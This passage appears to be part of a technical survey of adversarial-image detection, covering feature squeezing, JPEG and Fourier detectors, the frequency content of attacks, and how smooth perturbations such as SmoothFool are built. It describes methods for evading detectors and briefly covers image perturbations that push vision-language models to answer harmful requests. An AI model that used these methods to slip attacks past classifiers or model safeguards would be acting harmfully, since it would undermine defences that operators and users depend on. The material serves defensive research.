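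When the test attack differed from the training attack, the lowest accuracy was 86.2%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini–Wagner and tested on DAmageNet. The area under the curve was still 99.2%, so the network still ranked the images well, but its learned threshold no longer separated them well. A defender could correct the threshold only with some knowledge of the new images. Yang and colleagues also tested perturbations that induce vision-language models to answer harmful requests. Accuracy was 86.8% with a bound of 16 grey levels and 98.2% with no bound, so larger changes were again easier to detect.

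Yang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can separate adversarial from clean images using these features, provided that the perturbation moves the features further than they vary among images of the same class. Their experiments suggest that pixel-level noise may well meet this condition. Gradual shading changes gradients and high frequencies very little, and the proof does not guarantee that it would meet the condition.

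## Detectors that filter the image or read its frequencies

Most of the detectors in the previous section measure only the image, but feature squeezing relies on the classifier. It simplifies the image slightly, classifies it again and measures how much the output changes. An attack tunes its perturbation to exact pixel values, so a filter that changes those values may undo the attack, while an ordinary photograph should keep its label after mild filtering. Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi introduced the method in *Feature Squeezing*.

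### Feature squeezing step by step

1. The classifier gives the image a probability for each class.
2. A filter, called a squeezer, makes a simplified copy, and the same classifier gives the copy its own list of probabilities.
3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. This L1 distance runs from 0, when the lists are identical, to 2, when each puts all its probability on a different class.
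4. With several squeezers, the detector keeps the largest distance.
5. It flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold, set on clean images for a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The threshold of 1.14 is the one that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

| Image | Cat, dog, fox before squeezing | Cat, dog, fox after squeezing | L1 distance | Result |
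|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10 | Passes |
| Attacked cat, fragile attack | 0.04, 0.93, 0.03 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 1.52 | Flagged |
| Attacked cat, stable attack | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.92, 0.02 | 0.12 | Passes |

In the last row, the classifier labels the image a dog before and after squeezing, so the detector does not flag it. The detector measures only how much squeezing changes the classifier's output, so it misses any perturbation, however large, that has the same effect after squeezing.

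A distance of 1.14 means that 57% of the probability has moved to other classes. The threshold has to be this high because squeezing also disturbs clean photographs. One of the filters lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%. Squeezing hardly affects handwritten digits, so the threshold for MNIST is only 0.0029.

### Which filter undoes which change

Reducing the colour depth to i bits rounds each pixel value to one of 2ⁱ levels. With 4 bits, the 16 levels are 17 grey values apart, and every value from 111 to 127 becomes 119. The nine-pixel patch from the first section and its three altered versions all lie within that range, so the filter makes the four patches identical. The filter is therefore suited to removing faint changes to many pixels. However, even a small change can push a value across a rounding boundary. For example, 127 becomes 119, but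 129 becomes 136. A change of 17 or more always moves a pixel to a different level, so the filter does not remove the large changes made by a sparse attack.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. When the attacker raises the patch's centre pixel to 127, the nine values in order are 118, 119, 120, 120, 121, 122, 122, 123 and 127. The fifth is 121, the original value, and it would still be 121 if the attacker had raised the pixel to 255. The filter also returns 121 for the chequered patch, but 123 for the patch with 2 added everywhere.

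Median smoothing therefore leaves a uniform shift unchanged and gradual shading almost unchanged, as the pixel-difference filters do. A smooth perturbation that only just fools the classifier might still trigger the detector, because filtering also changes the underlying photograph. Later tests on colour attacks are relevant to this.

The third squeezer, non-local means, finds similar patches in a wider area and averages them. This tends to cancel out noise that differs between patches and leaves the edges they share.

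### Detection rates for feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues attacked 100 images with each method, then used half of the images to set thresholds and half to test, so each rate below is based on about 50 images. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial images that each squeezer flagged. For targeted attacks, the target was the class after the correct one in the list.

| Attack | 5-bit colour, CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median, CIFAR-10 | Non-local means, CIFAR-10 | All three, CIFAR-10 | All three, ImageNet |
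|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 43.4 |
| BIM | 5.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | 50.9 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 80.9 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 91.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 37.7 | 98.1 | 84.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 (sparse) | 9.6 | 98.1 | 7.7 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| JSMA (sparse) | 4.1 | 83.7 | 28.6 | 83.7 | not tested |

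The combined detector wrongly flagged 4.93% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 8.33% on ImageNet. On MNIST, rounding pixels to black or white combined with a 2×2 median filter detected 98% of all attacks and wrongly flagged 3.98% of clean images. On photographs, lowering the false-positive rate causes the detector to miss many more attacks. When Xu and colleagues reduced the rate to 1.28% on CIFAR-10, overall detection fell from 84.5% to 61.9%.

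Of these attacks, the detector most often misses FGSM, the oldest and simplest. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM make larger changes than their squeezers can undo. FGSM's average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, at about three times that of the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack. But BIM evaded detection far more often than the L∞ Carlini–Wagner attack, even though it changed the images less under both the L2 and L∞ norms. This may be because BIM succeeded with any wrong label, while Carlini–Wagner had to produce a chosen one, which may have required a more delicate perturbation.

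Later results are less favourable, including the near-total failure on L∞ PGD images that Aldahdooh and colleagues measured. *KoALA* (2025) tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of at most 2 grey levels and reports low detection rates for both FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, so the high rates for Carlini–Wagner in the table don't hold for every version of that attack. Feature squeezing remains a common baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses it with only a 2×2 median filter and sets the threshold at a 20% false-positive rate on training images. At that rate, the service with a million images in the first section would raise about 200,000 false alarms.

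### Sparse and one-pixel changes

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses differential evolution to find the one pixel to change. The attack keeps 400 candidates, each with a position and a colour. In each round it mixes them to make 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces an old one only if it does better. The attack needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients. It fooled three networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of CIFAR-10 images, and AlexNet, an older network, on 16% of ImageNet images.

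A median filter should remove a pixel whose value is much higher or lower than its neighbors', because in a window of four such a value can't be one of the two middle values. Su and colleagues didn't expect their attack to withstand squeezing detectors significantly better than other L0 attacks, but they didn't test this. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) reports that median filtering restored the original label for 98% of images from a pixel attack but only 9% from DeepFool. Xu and colleagues, however, measured 83% accuracy on DeepFool images from CIFAR-10 after median smoothing. The result for dense noise like DeepFool's evidently depends heavily on the classifier and the attack's settings.

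Even when the filter restores the right label, the detector may not flag the image. One-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 gave the wrong class an average probability of only 54% to 60%. If an attacked image has 0.57 on the wrong class and 0.43 on the right one, and the filter returns everything to the right class, the distance between the two predictions is 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14, which only just reaches the CIFAR-10 threshold. The detector still caught 84% of JSMA images despite their average confidence of 43%, perhaps because much of the remaining probability was on other wrong classes.

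Median smoothing thus covers the sparse changes that the Spatial Rich Model did not, at least where the altered pixels are isolated. It does not remove a printed patch, because a window inside the patch contains only patch pixels, so the median is one too. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) also lists detectors built only for the one-pixel attack, including one that uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reproduce images.

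### JPEG compression and other transformations

JPEG compression also simplifies an image. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the finer ones. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) suggests that this might counter adversarial perturbations because most classifiers learn from JPEG images, and a perturbation is unlikely to produce an image that JPEG compression could have produced. In its experiments, compression often reversed small FGSM perturbations but failed as they grew. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that compression easily removes DeepFool's minimal changes, and that even the lightest setting, quality 100, removes much of their effect.

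A detector can compare a classifier's predictions before and after compression, as in feature squeezing. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) instead compares two networks, one for raw images and one for JPEG images. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, the raw network classified 62.72% correctly and the JPEG network 81.59%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 18.87% of the attacked images, and the detector can use these disagreements to identify attacks.

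In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared nine kinds of transformation on ImageNet photographs. They measured how much each transformation changed the classifier's output using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), where p and q are a class's probabilities before and after the transformation. They chose each detection threshold using both clean and adversarial images, which gives the detector more information than a defender would normally have. The table shows the percentage of images flagged for selected settings.

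| Transformation | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | BIM | Clean images (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit colour | 100 | 41 | 9 | 33 |
| Gaussian noise | 98 | 45 | 44 | 29 |
| Median filter | 99 | 77 | 53 | 12 |
| Maximum filter | 96 | 71 | 88 | 21 |
| Removing the highest frequencies | 98 | 84 | 13 | 8 |
| Shifting by 3 pixels each way | 99 | 67 | 44 | 7 |
| Horizontal flip | 99 | 80 | 41 | 12 |
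| Rotation by −10° | 96 | 74 | 58 | 10 |
| Enlarging by a factor of 1.2 | 100 | 75 | 8 | 11 |

The detector catches Carlini–Wagner images with nearly every transformation but often misses BIM images. With 4-bit colour, it flags 9% of BIM images and 33% of clean ones. The average divergence was 0.014 for BIM images and 0.062 for clean images, so the wrong answers on BIM images were more stable than right answers usually are. No threshold on this score can separate such images from clean ones in the intended direction, with adversarial images scoring higher. The maximum filter, which replaces each pixel with the highest value nearby, catches 88% of BIM images, but it alters photographs so much that the detector also flags a fifth of the clean ones.

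Liu, Zhao and colleagues concluded that no single transformation works against all attacks. They trained a small network on nine of the scores, which raised the area under the curve from 0.90 for the best single transformation to 0.97. The training and test images came from the same three attacks.

### Reading the frequencies directly

Compression and smoothing remove certain frequencies and leave the classifier to react. A Fourier detector examines the frequencies themselves. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies and directions. For an image X of N by N pixels, the entry for horizontal and vertical frequencies l and k is

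F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixels (m, n). Each entry is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the position of the crests. If a pattern slides sideways and wraps round at the edge, the phases change and the magnitudes stay the same. A detector can therefore learn that an attack strengthens certain waves wherever in the picture it does so.

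In ordinary photographs the magnitudes fall steeply as frequency rises, so *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) measures changes in magnitude as percentages. A faint perturbation is a tiny percentage of a strong low-frequency wave but may be a large percentage of a weak high-frequency one. Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the zero-frequency entry, which is the sum of all pixel values. A small shift changes this sum by far less than it differs between a dark photograph and a bright one.

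In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) computed the magnitudes for each colour channel of a 32 by 32 image, which gives 3,072 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers to a probability. A second detector applies the same transform to feature maps, the grids of numbers that the network's layers produce from the image. The images came from CIFAR-10. The FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks had a bound of about 8 grey levels. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

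| Attack | Magnitudes of the image | Magnitudes of feature maps | Phases of feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.1 | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| BIM | 93.5 | 99.2 | 98.0 |
| PGD | 93.6 | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| DeepFool | 58.0 | 72.0 | 86.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 54.7 | 69.9 | 86.8 |

The phases of the image itself were useless for detection, with results between 50% and 53% for every attack. In the feature maps, phase worked better than magnitude against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10, but magnitude worked better on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. DeepFool became easier to detect deeper in the network, with the area under the curve for magnitudes rising from 62% in the first layers to 95% in the last, presumably because the effect of the faint perturbation grows through the layers until it changes the label.

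Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. Detectors that used the image's Fourier magnitudes transferred well among FGSM, BIM and PGD, with areas under the ROC curve above 97%. But a detector trained on the Fourier magnitudes of feature maps from Carlini–Wagner images scored 33% on DeepFool, which is worse than guessing.

### Perturbation size and the AutoAttack results

AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with FAB, which looks for a minimal change, and Square Attack, which alters square regions by random search. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, report detection accuracies of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet for a detector that uses only the image's magnitudes. These figures are the shares of adversarial images caught and don't account for false alarms. The paper also gives F1 scores,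 which combine missed attacks and false alarms. The false-positive rate can be calculated from them if the test sets held equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The last column of each pair below gives the rate calculated on that assumption.

| Bound in grey levels | CIFAR-10: attacks flagged | CIFAR-10: clean images flagged | ImageNet: attacks flagged | ImageNet: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
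| 8 | 100% | about 4% | 99.3% | about 29% |
| 4 | 99.7% | about 13% | 91.3% | about 45% |
| 2 | 94.7% | about 28% | 72.0% | about 67% |
| 1 | 77.3% | about 41% | 56.3% | about 55% |

At a bound of 1 grey level, the ImageNet detector flags clean and adversarial images about equally often, while AutoAttack still fools the classifier on 99.9% of images. An attacker can therefore evade the detector by making the perturbation fainter, with almost no drop in success rate. Using feature maps improves detection. At a bound of 8 levels on ImageNet, the detector that reads them catches 98.7% of attacks and flags about 5% of clean images.

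The main test also covered a narrower range of attacks than the name AutoAttack suggests. AutoAttack's standard mode runs four attacks in sequence, starting with PGD, and gives each one only the images on which the previous ones failed. PGD rarely fails against an undefended classifier, so most of the test images were probably PGD images. When Lorenz and colleagues ran the four attacks separately on CIFAR-10, the image-only detector had F1 scores of 94 and 91 for the two versions of PGD, but 60 for FAB and 64 for Square Attack. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that flagged every image would score 67.

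In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021) added a map of local randomness, called entropy, to the magnitudes and phases, and trained a neural network on all three. Accuracy was 99% for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 but about 50% for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet. The dataset alone doesn't explain this gap, since the detector also did well against FGSM and PGD on ImageNet. The table lists all eight results by relative perturbation size, with the faintest set to 1.

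| Attack and dataset | Relative size | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 269 | 99.5 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 182 | 99.2 |
| FGSM, ImageNet | 148 | 98.8 |
| PGD, ImageNet | 32 | 96.7 |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | 21 | 72.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 62.6 |
| DeepFool, ImageNet | 6 | 51.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ImageNet | 1 | 50.7 |

Accuracy falls with each increase in image size. Shah and colleagues give the same explanation, that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner add only as much perturbation as is necessary and can spread it more thinly in a larger image. A faint perturbation can still be detectable, as the steganalysis network SRNet's results on ImageNet showed, though those came from a different experiment with its own perturbation sizes.

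Fourier detectors that use only the image therefore cover nearly the opposite range of perturbations from feature squeezing. They detect FGSM, BIM and PGD, which add a lot of noise, but miss the small perturbations that feature squeezing easily undoes.

### Are adversarial changes high-frequency?

Many detectors rest on the assumption that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. Yang and colleagues, for instance, chose the frequency features in *FeatureLens* because perturbations tend to amplify high-frequency components. If this were true of all attacks, a detector of high-frequency anomalies could in principle detect them all.

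Harder and colleagues tested which frequencies their detector needs by giving it one band at a time. For BIM on CIFAR-10, the area under the curve was 98.0% with the band from 8 to 16 and 98.5% with the band from 16 to 24. It was only 53.8% with the band from 0 to 8 and 59.0% with the band from 24 to 32. They concluded that adversarial attacks are a mid-frequency issue, but the band numbering allows another reading. A row of 32 pixels has only 17 distinct frequencies, from 0 to 16, and in the formula above, entries 17 to 31 mirror entries 15 to 1. If the bands follow that order, the two middle bands contain the highest frequencies and the two outer bands the lowest, which would also explain why the scores within each pair are similar.

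Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset. They modified PGD to keep only chosen frequencies of the gradient at each step, and measured how well classifiers withstood attacks at each frequency. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers were most vulnerable at high frequencies. On ImageNet and its smaller version, Tiny ImageNet, unrestricted PGD produced perturbations concentrated in low and middle frequencies. The pattern held for a second network architecture, for resized images and for attacks with an L2 bound.

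A training experiment supported the same conclusion. Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, and accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Classifiers for larger photographs seem to depend much more on coarse structure, which gives an attacker a reason to alter it.

They also explain why the high-frequency view became popular. Blurring and JPEG compression, which both remove high frequencies, undid early attacks, mostly on CIFAR-10. But nobody could run the opposite test of removing the low frequencies, because that also removes most of what identifies the object. So the success of a blur can't establish which frequencies the perturbation was in.

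Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, partly avoided this problem by exchanging frequencies between a clean image and its adversarial version, which keeps the picture's content in place. Accuracy gradually fell as they included higher frequencies from the adversarial version. They also passed both versions through filters that keep only frequencies below a limit. Convolutional networks, the older standard design, were nearly as accurate on adversarial images as on clean ones at low frequencies, but a gap appeared as the filters let through higher frequencies. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, already had a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies.

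Their results for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet seem to conflict with those of Maiya and colleagues, who found that lower frequencies mattered more on that dataset. But the two groups measured different things. One measured the effect of filtering a finished attack, and the other measured the success of attacks confined to a frequency. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) agrees with Maiya and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet but reports that CIFAR-10 classifiers are sensitive to both low and high frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the literature's findings contradictory.

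According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), adversarial training protects classifiers mainly against high-frequency perturbations and leaves them more vulnerable to low-frequency ones. Maiya and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, but on the ImageNet datasets adversarial training helped at all frequencies. Both the 3×3 filter and SRNet had more trouble with attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, possibly because the perturbations shift towards lower frequencies.

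Work from 2026 mostly supports the view that no single frequency band is responsible. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) analysed PGD perturbations and found that an ordinary ImageNet classifier relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using PGD restricted to low frequencies, restricted to high frequencies or unrestricted. All three attacks were highly effective.

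Detector designers still disagree about how attacks change an image's frequencies. *DE-FIVE* (2026), which detects images made to manipulate vision-language models, uses the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy and is designed for attacks that lower it, whereas *FeatureLens* is designed for attacks that strengthen the high frequencies. A classifier trained on examples can learn either direction, but the direction it learns from one kind of attack may be wrong for another. Clean images can also have strong high frequencies. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) deals with networks that enlarge pictures by adding fine detail, so its detector has to separate high frequencies added by an attack from legitimate ones.

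Other attacks could also use different frequencies from PGD. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) makes its changes through a generative model instead of altering pixels directly. Its perturbations lie close to zero frequency, while those of pixel-based attacks retain more high-frequency content. A detector trained to look for extra high-frequency energy would find much less of it in these images.

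## How spatially smooth perturbations are made

The standard attacks update every pixel separately, which is why their perturbations look like faint noise. An attacker can instead force neighbouring pixels to change by similar amounts, and researchers have done this in two ways. A low-frequency perturbation varies gradually across the whole image, whatever the image shows. An image-guided perturbation varies gradually only where the original image does, so it stays even across a clear sky but may be noisy in grass and may jump at the outline of a roof.

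A low-frequency perturbation leaves almost no residual for a detector that compares neighbouring pixels. An image-guided perturbation leaves residuals, but mostly where the photograph already has large ones.

*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why an attacker might want a smooth perturbation. Printers and cameras reproduce gradual changes better than pixel-level noise, and many defences remove noise. Viewers who notice a smooth change may also take it for a natural shadow, so the attacker can make a larger one.

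### SmoothFool: gradual changes everywhere

The attack needs a measure of roughness. If r is the perturbation and h is a blurring filter, r∗h is the blurred perturbation, and the roughness is

Ω(r) = ‖r − r∗h‖²

A perturbation's roughness is the sum of the squared differences between the perturbation and a blurred copy of it. Blurring hardly alters a perturbation that changes gradually across the image, so its roughness is near zero. A chequered pattern blurs away to almost nothing, so its roughness is close to the sum of its squared pixel changes. Dabouei and colleagues use a Gaussian blur and state its width as a standard deviation in pixels.

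The ideal perturbation would change the label while keeping ‖r‖ + λΩ(r) as low as possible, where λ sets the balance between size and roughness. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so SmoothFool approximates it with the help of DeepFool:

1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby image x_p that lies on the classifier's boundary.
2. Treat the boundary there as flat and compute its normal vector w, the direction perpendicular to it. This is the gradient of the new class's score minus the gradient of the old class's score.
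3. Blur w with a low-pass filter g to get a smooth direction w̃ = g∗w.
4. Move along w̃ until the image reaches the flat boundary: r = [wᵀ(x_p − x) / wᵀw̃] · w̃.
5. Bring all pixels back into the valid range. If the label has not changed, because the real boundary is curved, repeat from the new image.

DeepFool takes the shortest route, which is to move along w itself. This produces noise, because the gradients of neural networks contain a lot of high-frequency detail.

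### The step on four pixels

For example, a linear classifier might weight a row of four pixels by 3, −1, 3 and −1. Its label changes when the score falls below 0, and the current image scores 40. For a linear classifier, the step simplifies to r = −(score / wᵀw̃) · w̃.

Suppose the blur replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, repeating the end values at the borders. The blurred weights w̃ are then 2, 1, 1 and 0, so wᵀw̃ = 3·2 − 1·1 + 3·1 − 1·0 = 8, and the step is −40/8 = −5 times w̃. The table compares this blur with no blur and with one wide enough to average the whole row. The roughness column uses the first blur in all three cases.

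| Direction of the step | Change to the four pixels | L2 size | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, as in DeepFool | −6, 2, −6, 2 | 8.9 | 40 |
| Weights after the short blur | −10, −5, −5, 0 | 12.2 | 6.25 |
| Weights averaged over the row | −10, −10, −10, −10 | 20 | 0 |

All three changes bring the score to 0, so an attacker would make them slightly larger. The smoother ones are larger because they aren't perpendicular to the boundary. If θ is the angle between w and w̃, the smooth perturbation is 1/cos θ times as large as the smallest possible one. Here θ is 43° for the short blur and 63° for the full average. With weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the average would be zero, so no uniform change could move the score.

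### Why ordinary clipping fails

Large steps push some pixels past the limits of 0 and 255, and most attacks clip those pixels back to the limit. Suppose an attack adds 20 to a row of pixels with the values 100, 100, 250 and 100. The third pixel would reach 270, so it is clipped to 255. The actual changes are then 20, 20, 5 and 20, which puts a sharp notch in a perturbation that was even. This happens wherever the photograph has bright or dark detail, so the clipped perturbation contains outlines of the picture.

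SmoothFool spreads the correction over the surrounding pixels instead. Its SmoothClip procedure marks the pixels that are out of range, blurs the marks with the same filter g, scales the result in proportion to the largest excess, and subtracts it from the perturbation. It repeats this until every pixel is in range.

### How smooth the perturbation can be

Dabouei and colleagues measured how wide the blur could get before the attack began to fail, counting only images the classifier had labelled correctly. The attack fooled every network on every such image up to a width of 4.1 pixels on MNIST, 8.4 on CIFAR-10 and 19.3 on ImageNet. Its success rate fell to 20% at 7.8 pixels on MNIST, 124 on CIFAR-10 and 165 on ImageNet.

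On CIFAR-10, about half the images were still misclassified at a blur width of 32.8 pixels, roughly the width of the images. At that width, the perturbation is nearly constant within each colour channel, so it amounts to a slight tint over the whole picture.

The next table gives perturbation sizes on ImageNet at a blur width of 2, where both attacks succeeded on more than 99.9% of images. Sizes are average L2 distances with pixel values from 0 to 1. The rough share, measured with a blur width of 1, is the roughness divided by the squared size.

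| Classifier | DeepFool size | SmoothFool size | Ratio | DeepFool rough share | SmoothFool rough share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 87% | 5% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 83% | 4% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 2.0 | 85% | 4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 2.0 | 80% | 4% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.1 | 66% | 5% |

Dabouei and colleagues report that smooth perturbations are 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's on all datasets. That ratio holds for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10, where SmoothFool's perturbations averaged 1.60 in size and DeepFool's about 0.2, a ratio of about eight. The larger ratio on CIFAR-10 fits the fact that a 2-pixel blur removes more of the structure in a picture 32 pixels wide than in a large photograph. It also fits the finding of Maiya and colleagues that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are most vulnerable at high frequencies.

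Even the larger ImageNet perturbations, with a size of 0.58, change a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by a root-mean-square of only about 0.4 grey levels. Saving the picture in whole grey levels removes changes smaller than half a level, so an attacker who has to submit an image file would need a stronger perturbation.

Building smoothness into the step worked much better than adding a roughness penalty to an ordinary gradient attack. On ImageNet, the penalty attack fooled the classifiers on only 58% to 66% of images, with perturbations at least six times as large as SmoothFool's. According to the published version of *SmoothFool* (2020), the penalty attack also took 24.5 seconds per image on VGG-16, while SmoothFool took 0.55 to 1.13 seconds, depending on the blur.

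### Some classes are more exposed than others

SmoothFool's success rate varies widely between classes, which an average doesn't show. With a blur width of 100 on CIFAR-10, it fooled a small network called VGG-F on 52% of bird images but 6.5% of automobile images. It fooled ResNet-18 on 53% of dogs and 2% of automobiles. The averages over all ten classes were 38% for VGG-F and 28% for ResNet-18. The success rate also depends on the network. At a width of 20, VGG-F mislabelled every cat, while ResNet-18 mislabelled 65% of them.

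Dabouei and colleagues don't explain why automobiles resist very smooth attacks. One possibility is that they come in many colours, so a classifier learns to ignore their overall tint, whereas the colour of an animal or its background is more informative. Whatever the reason, a test set with many automobiles would make these attacks look weaker than they are.

### Smooth perturbations on other networks

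An attacker often has no access to the target network and has to prepare the image on another one. Dabouei and colleagues found that smoothing made such images succeed more often, although most still failed. They scaled their perturbations to a largest change of 16 grey levels and tried images made for VGG-16 on two other networks. Going from no smoothing to a blur width of 10 raised the success rate from 12.6% to 20.7% on ResNet-101 and from 8.9% to 15.3% on Inception-v3.

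Smoothing also made universal perturbations more effective. In these attacks, the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. A pattern made for VGG-16 fooled that network on 78.3% of images without smoothing and 84.5% with a blur width of 10. On three of the four other networks tested, success peaked at a width of 5 and then declined. Smoother patterns need to be larger, and the limit on their size eventually stops them from working.

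### Perturbations that follow the image

A low-frequency perturbation ignores what is in the picture. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth adversarial examples*, wanted one that is "smooth like" the original. They borrowed a technique called graph-Laplacian smoothing, which treats each pixel as a point in a network and links it to its neighbours. The strength of the link between pixels i and j is

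wᵢⱼ = (similarity of their colours) × (closeness of their positions)

Two neighbouring pixels of blue sky have a strong link. A sky pixel and a roof pixel next to it have a weak one, and distant pixels usually have none.

Given any noisy perturbation z, the method finds the smooth perturbation r that minimises

(α/2) · Σ wᵢⱼ · ‖r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ‖² + (1 − α) · ‖r − z‖²

The first term penalises differences between strongly linked pixels. The hats mean that each pixel's change is first divided by the square root of its total link strength. The second term keeps r close to z. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. At 0 the perturbation is unchanged, and near 1 only its smoothest part remains. Zhang and colleagues used 0.95 for MNIST and 0.997 for ImageNet. They also rescale the result so that smoothing leaves a constant input unchanged.

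For example, a row of pixels might have the values 100, 100, 200 and 200. The first two pixels have a link of strength 1, as do the last two. The link across the edge between the two pairs is weak enough to treat as 0. The noisy perturbation is 6, 0, −6, 0.

| α | Perturbation after smoothing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 0, −6, 0 |
| 0.5 | 4, 2, −4, −2 |
| 0.95 | 3.08, 2.92, −3.08, −2.92 |
| close to 1 | 3, 3, −3, −3 |

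The perturbation becomes uniform on each side of the edge but still jumps from 3 grey levels to −3 across it, so the step of 100 in the original picture becomes 94 in the altered one. A viewer is unlikely to notice this, and SPAM and the 3×3 filter detector also largely ignore sharp edges.

### Putting the smoothing inside the attack

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of adding this smoothing to existing attacks. The simpler one, which they call "quick and dirty", smooths the gradient at every step of L2-bounded PGD before the attack changes the pixels. For some images, the smoothed gradient has little in common with the original, so each step hardly affects the classifier's output and the attack needs a larger perturbation to succeed.

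Their main attack changes the Carlini–Wagner method more thoroughly. It searches over unrestricted perturbations z but adds only the smoothed version of z to the image, so every perturbation it tries is smooth. It measures the perturbation's size and its effect on the classifier after smoothing. The search can correct for whatever the smoothing removes, because smoothing is linear and the gradient passes through it easily.

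The tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and two classifiers. Each pair shows the success rate and the average L2 size of the successful perturbations.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNetV2-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97%, 5.92 | 92%, 8.20 |
| PGD, L2 version | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| PGD with smoothed gradients | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| Smooth Carlini–Wagner | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |

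Smoothing reduced the size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations by almost 40% with hardly any loss of success. Zhang and colleagues found this surprising and wrote that smoothness had involved no trade-off. The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack must have produced perturbations well above the minimum size, because every smooth perturbation was also available to it. The PGD results confirm this, since even the smooth attack's perturbations were about 1.7 times as large as PGD's on both classifiers.

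These sizes are much larger than SmoothFool's, which averaged 0.35 on Inception-v3. The two studies used different images and search settings, so the ratios within each study are more informative than comparing sizes across them.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the images with a measure called most apparent distortion, which matched human judgements best of fifteen measures in an earlier user study. The smooth attack scored better than the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on 93% of the ImageNet pictures. It did worst on pictures with long flat stripes, where few smooth perturbations are available. It was also slower, taking 205 seconds per image instead of 47.

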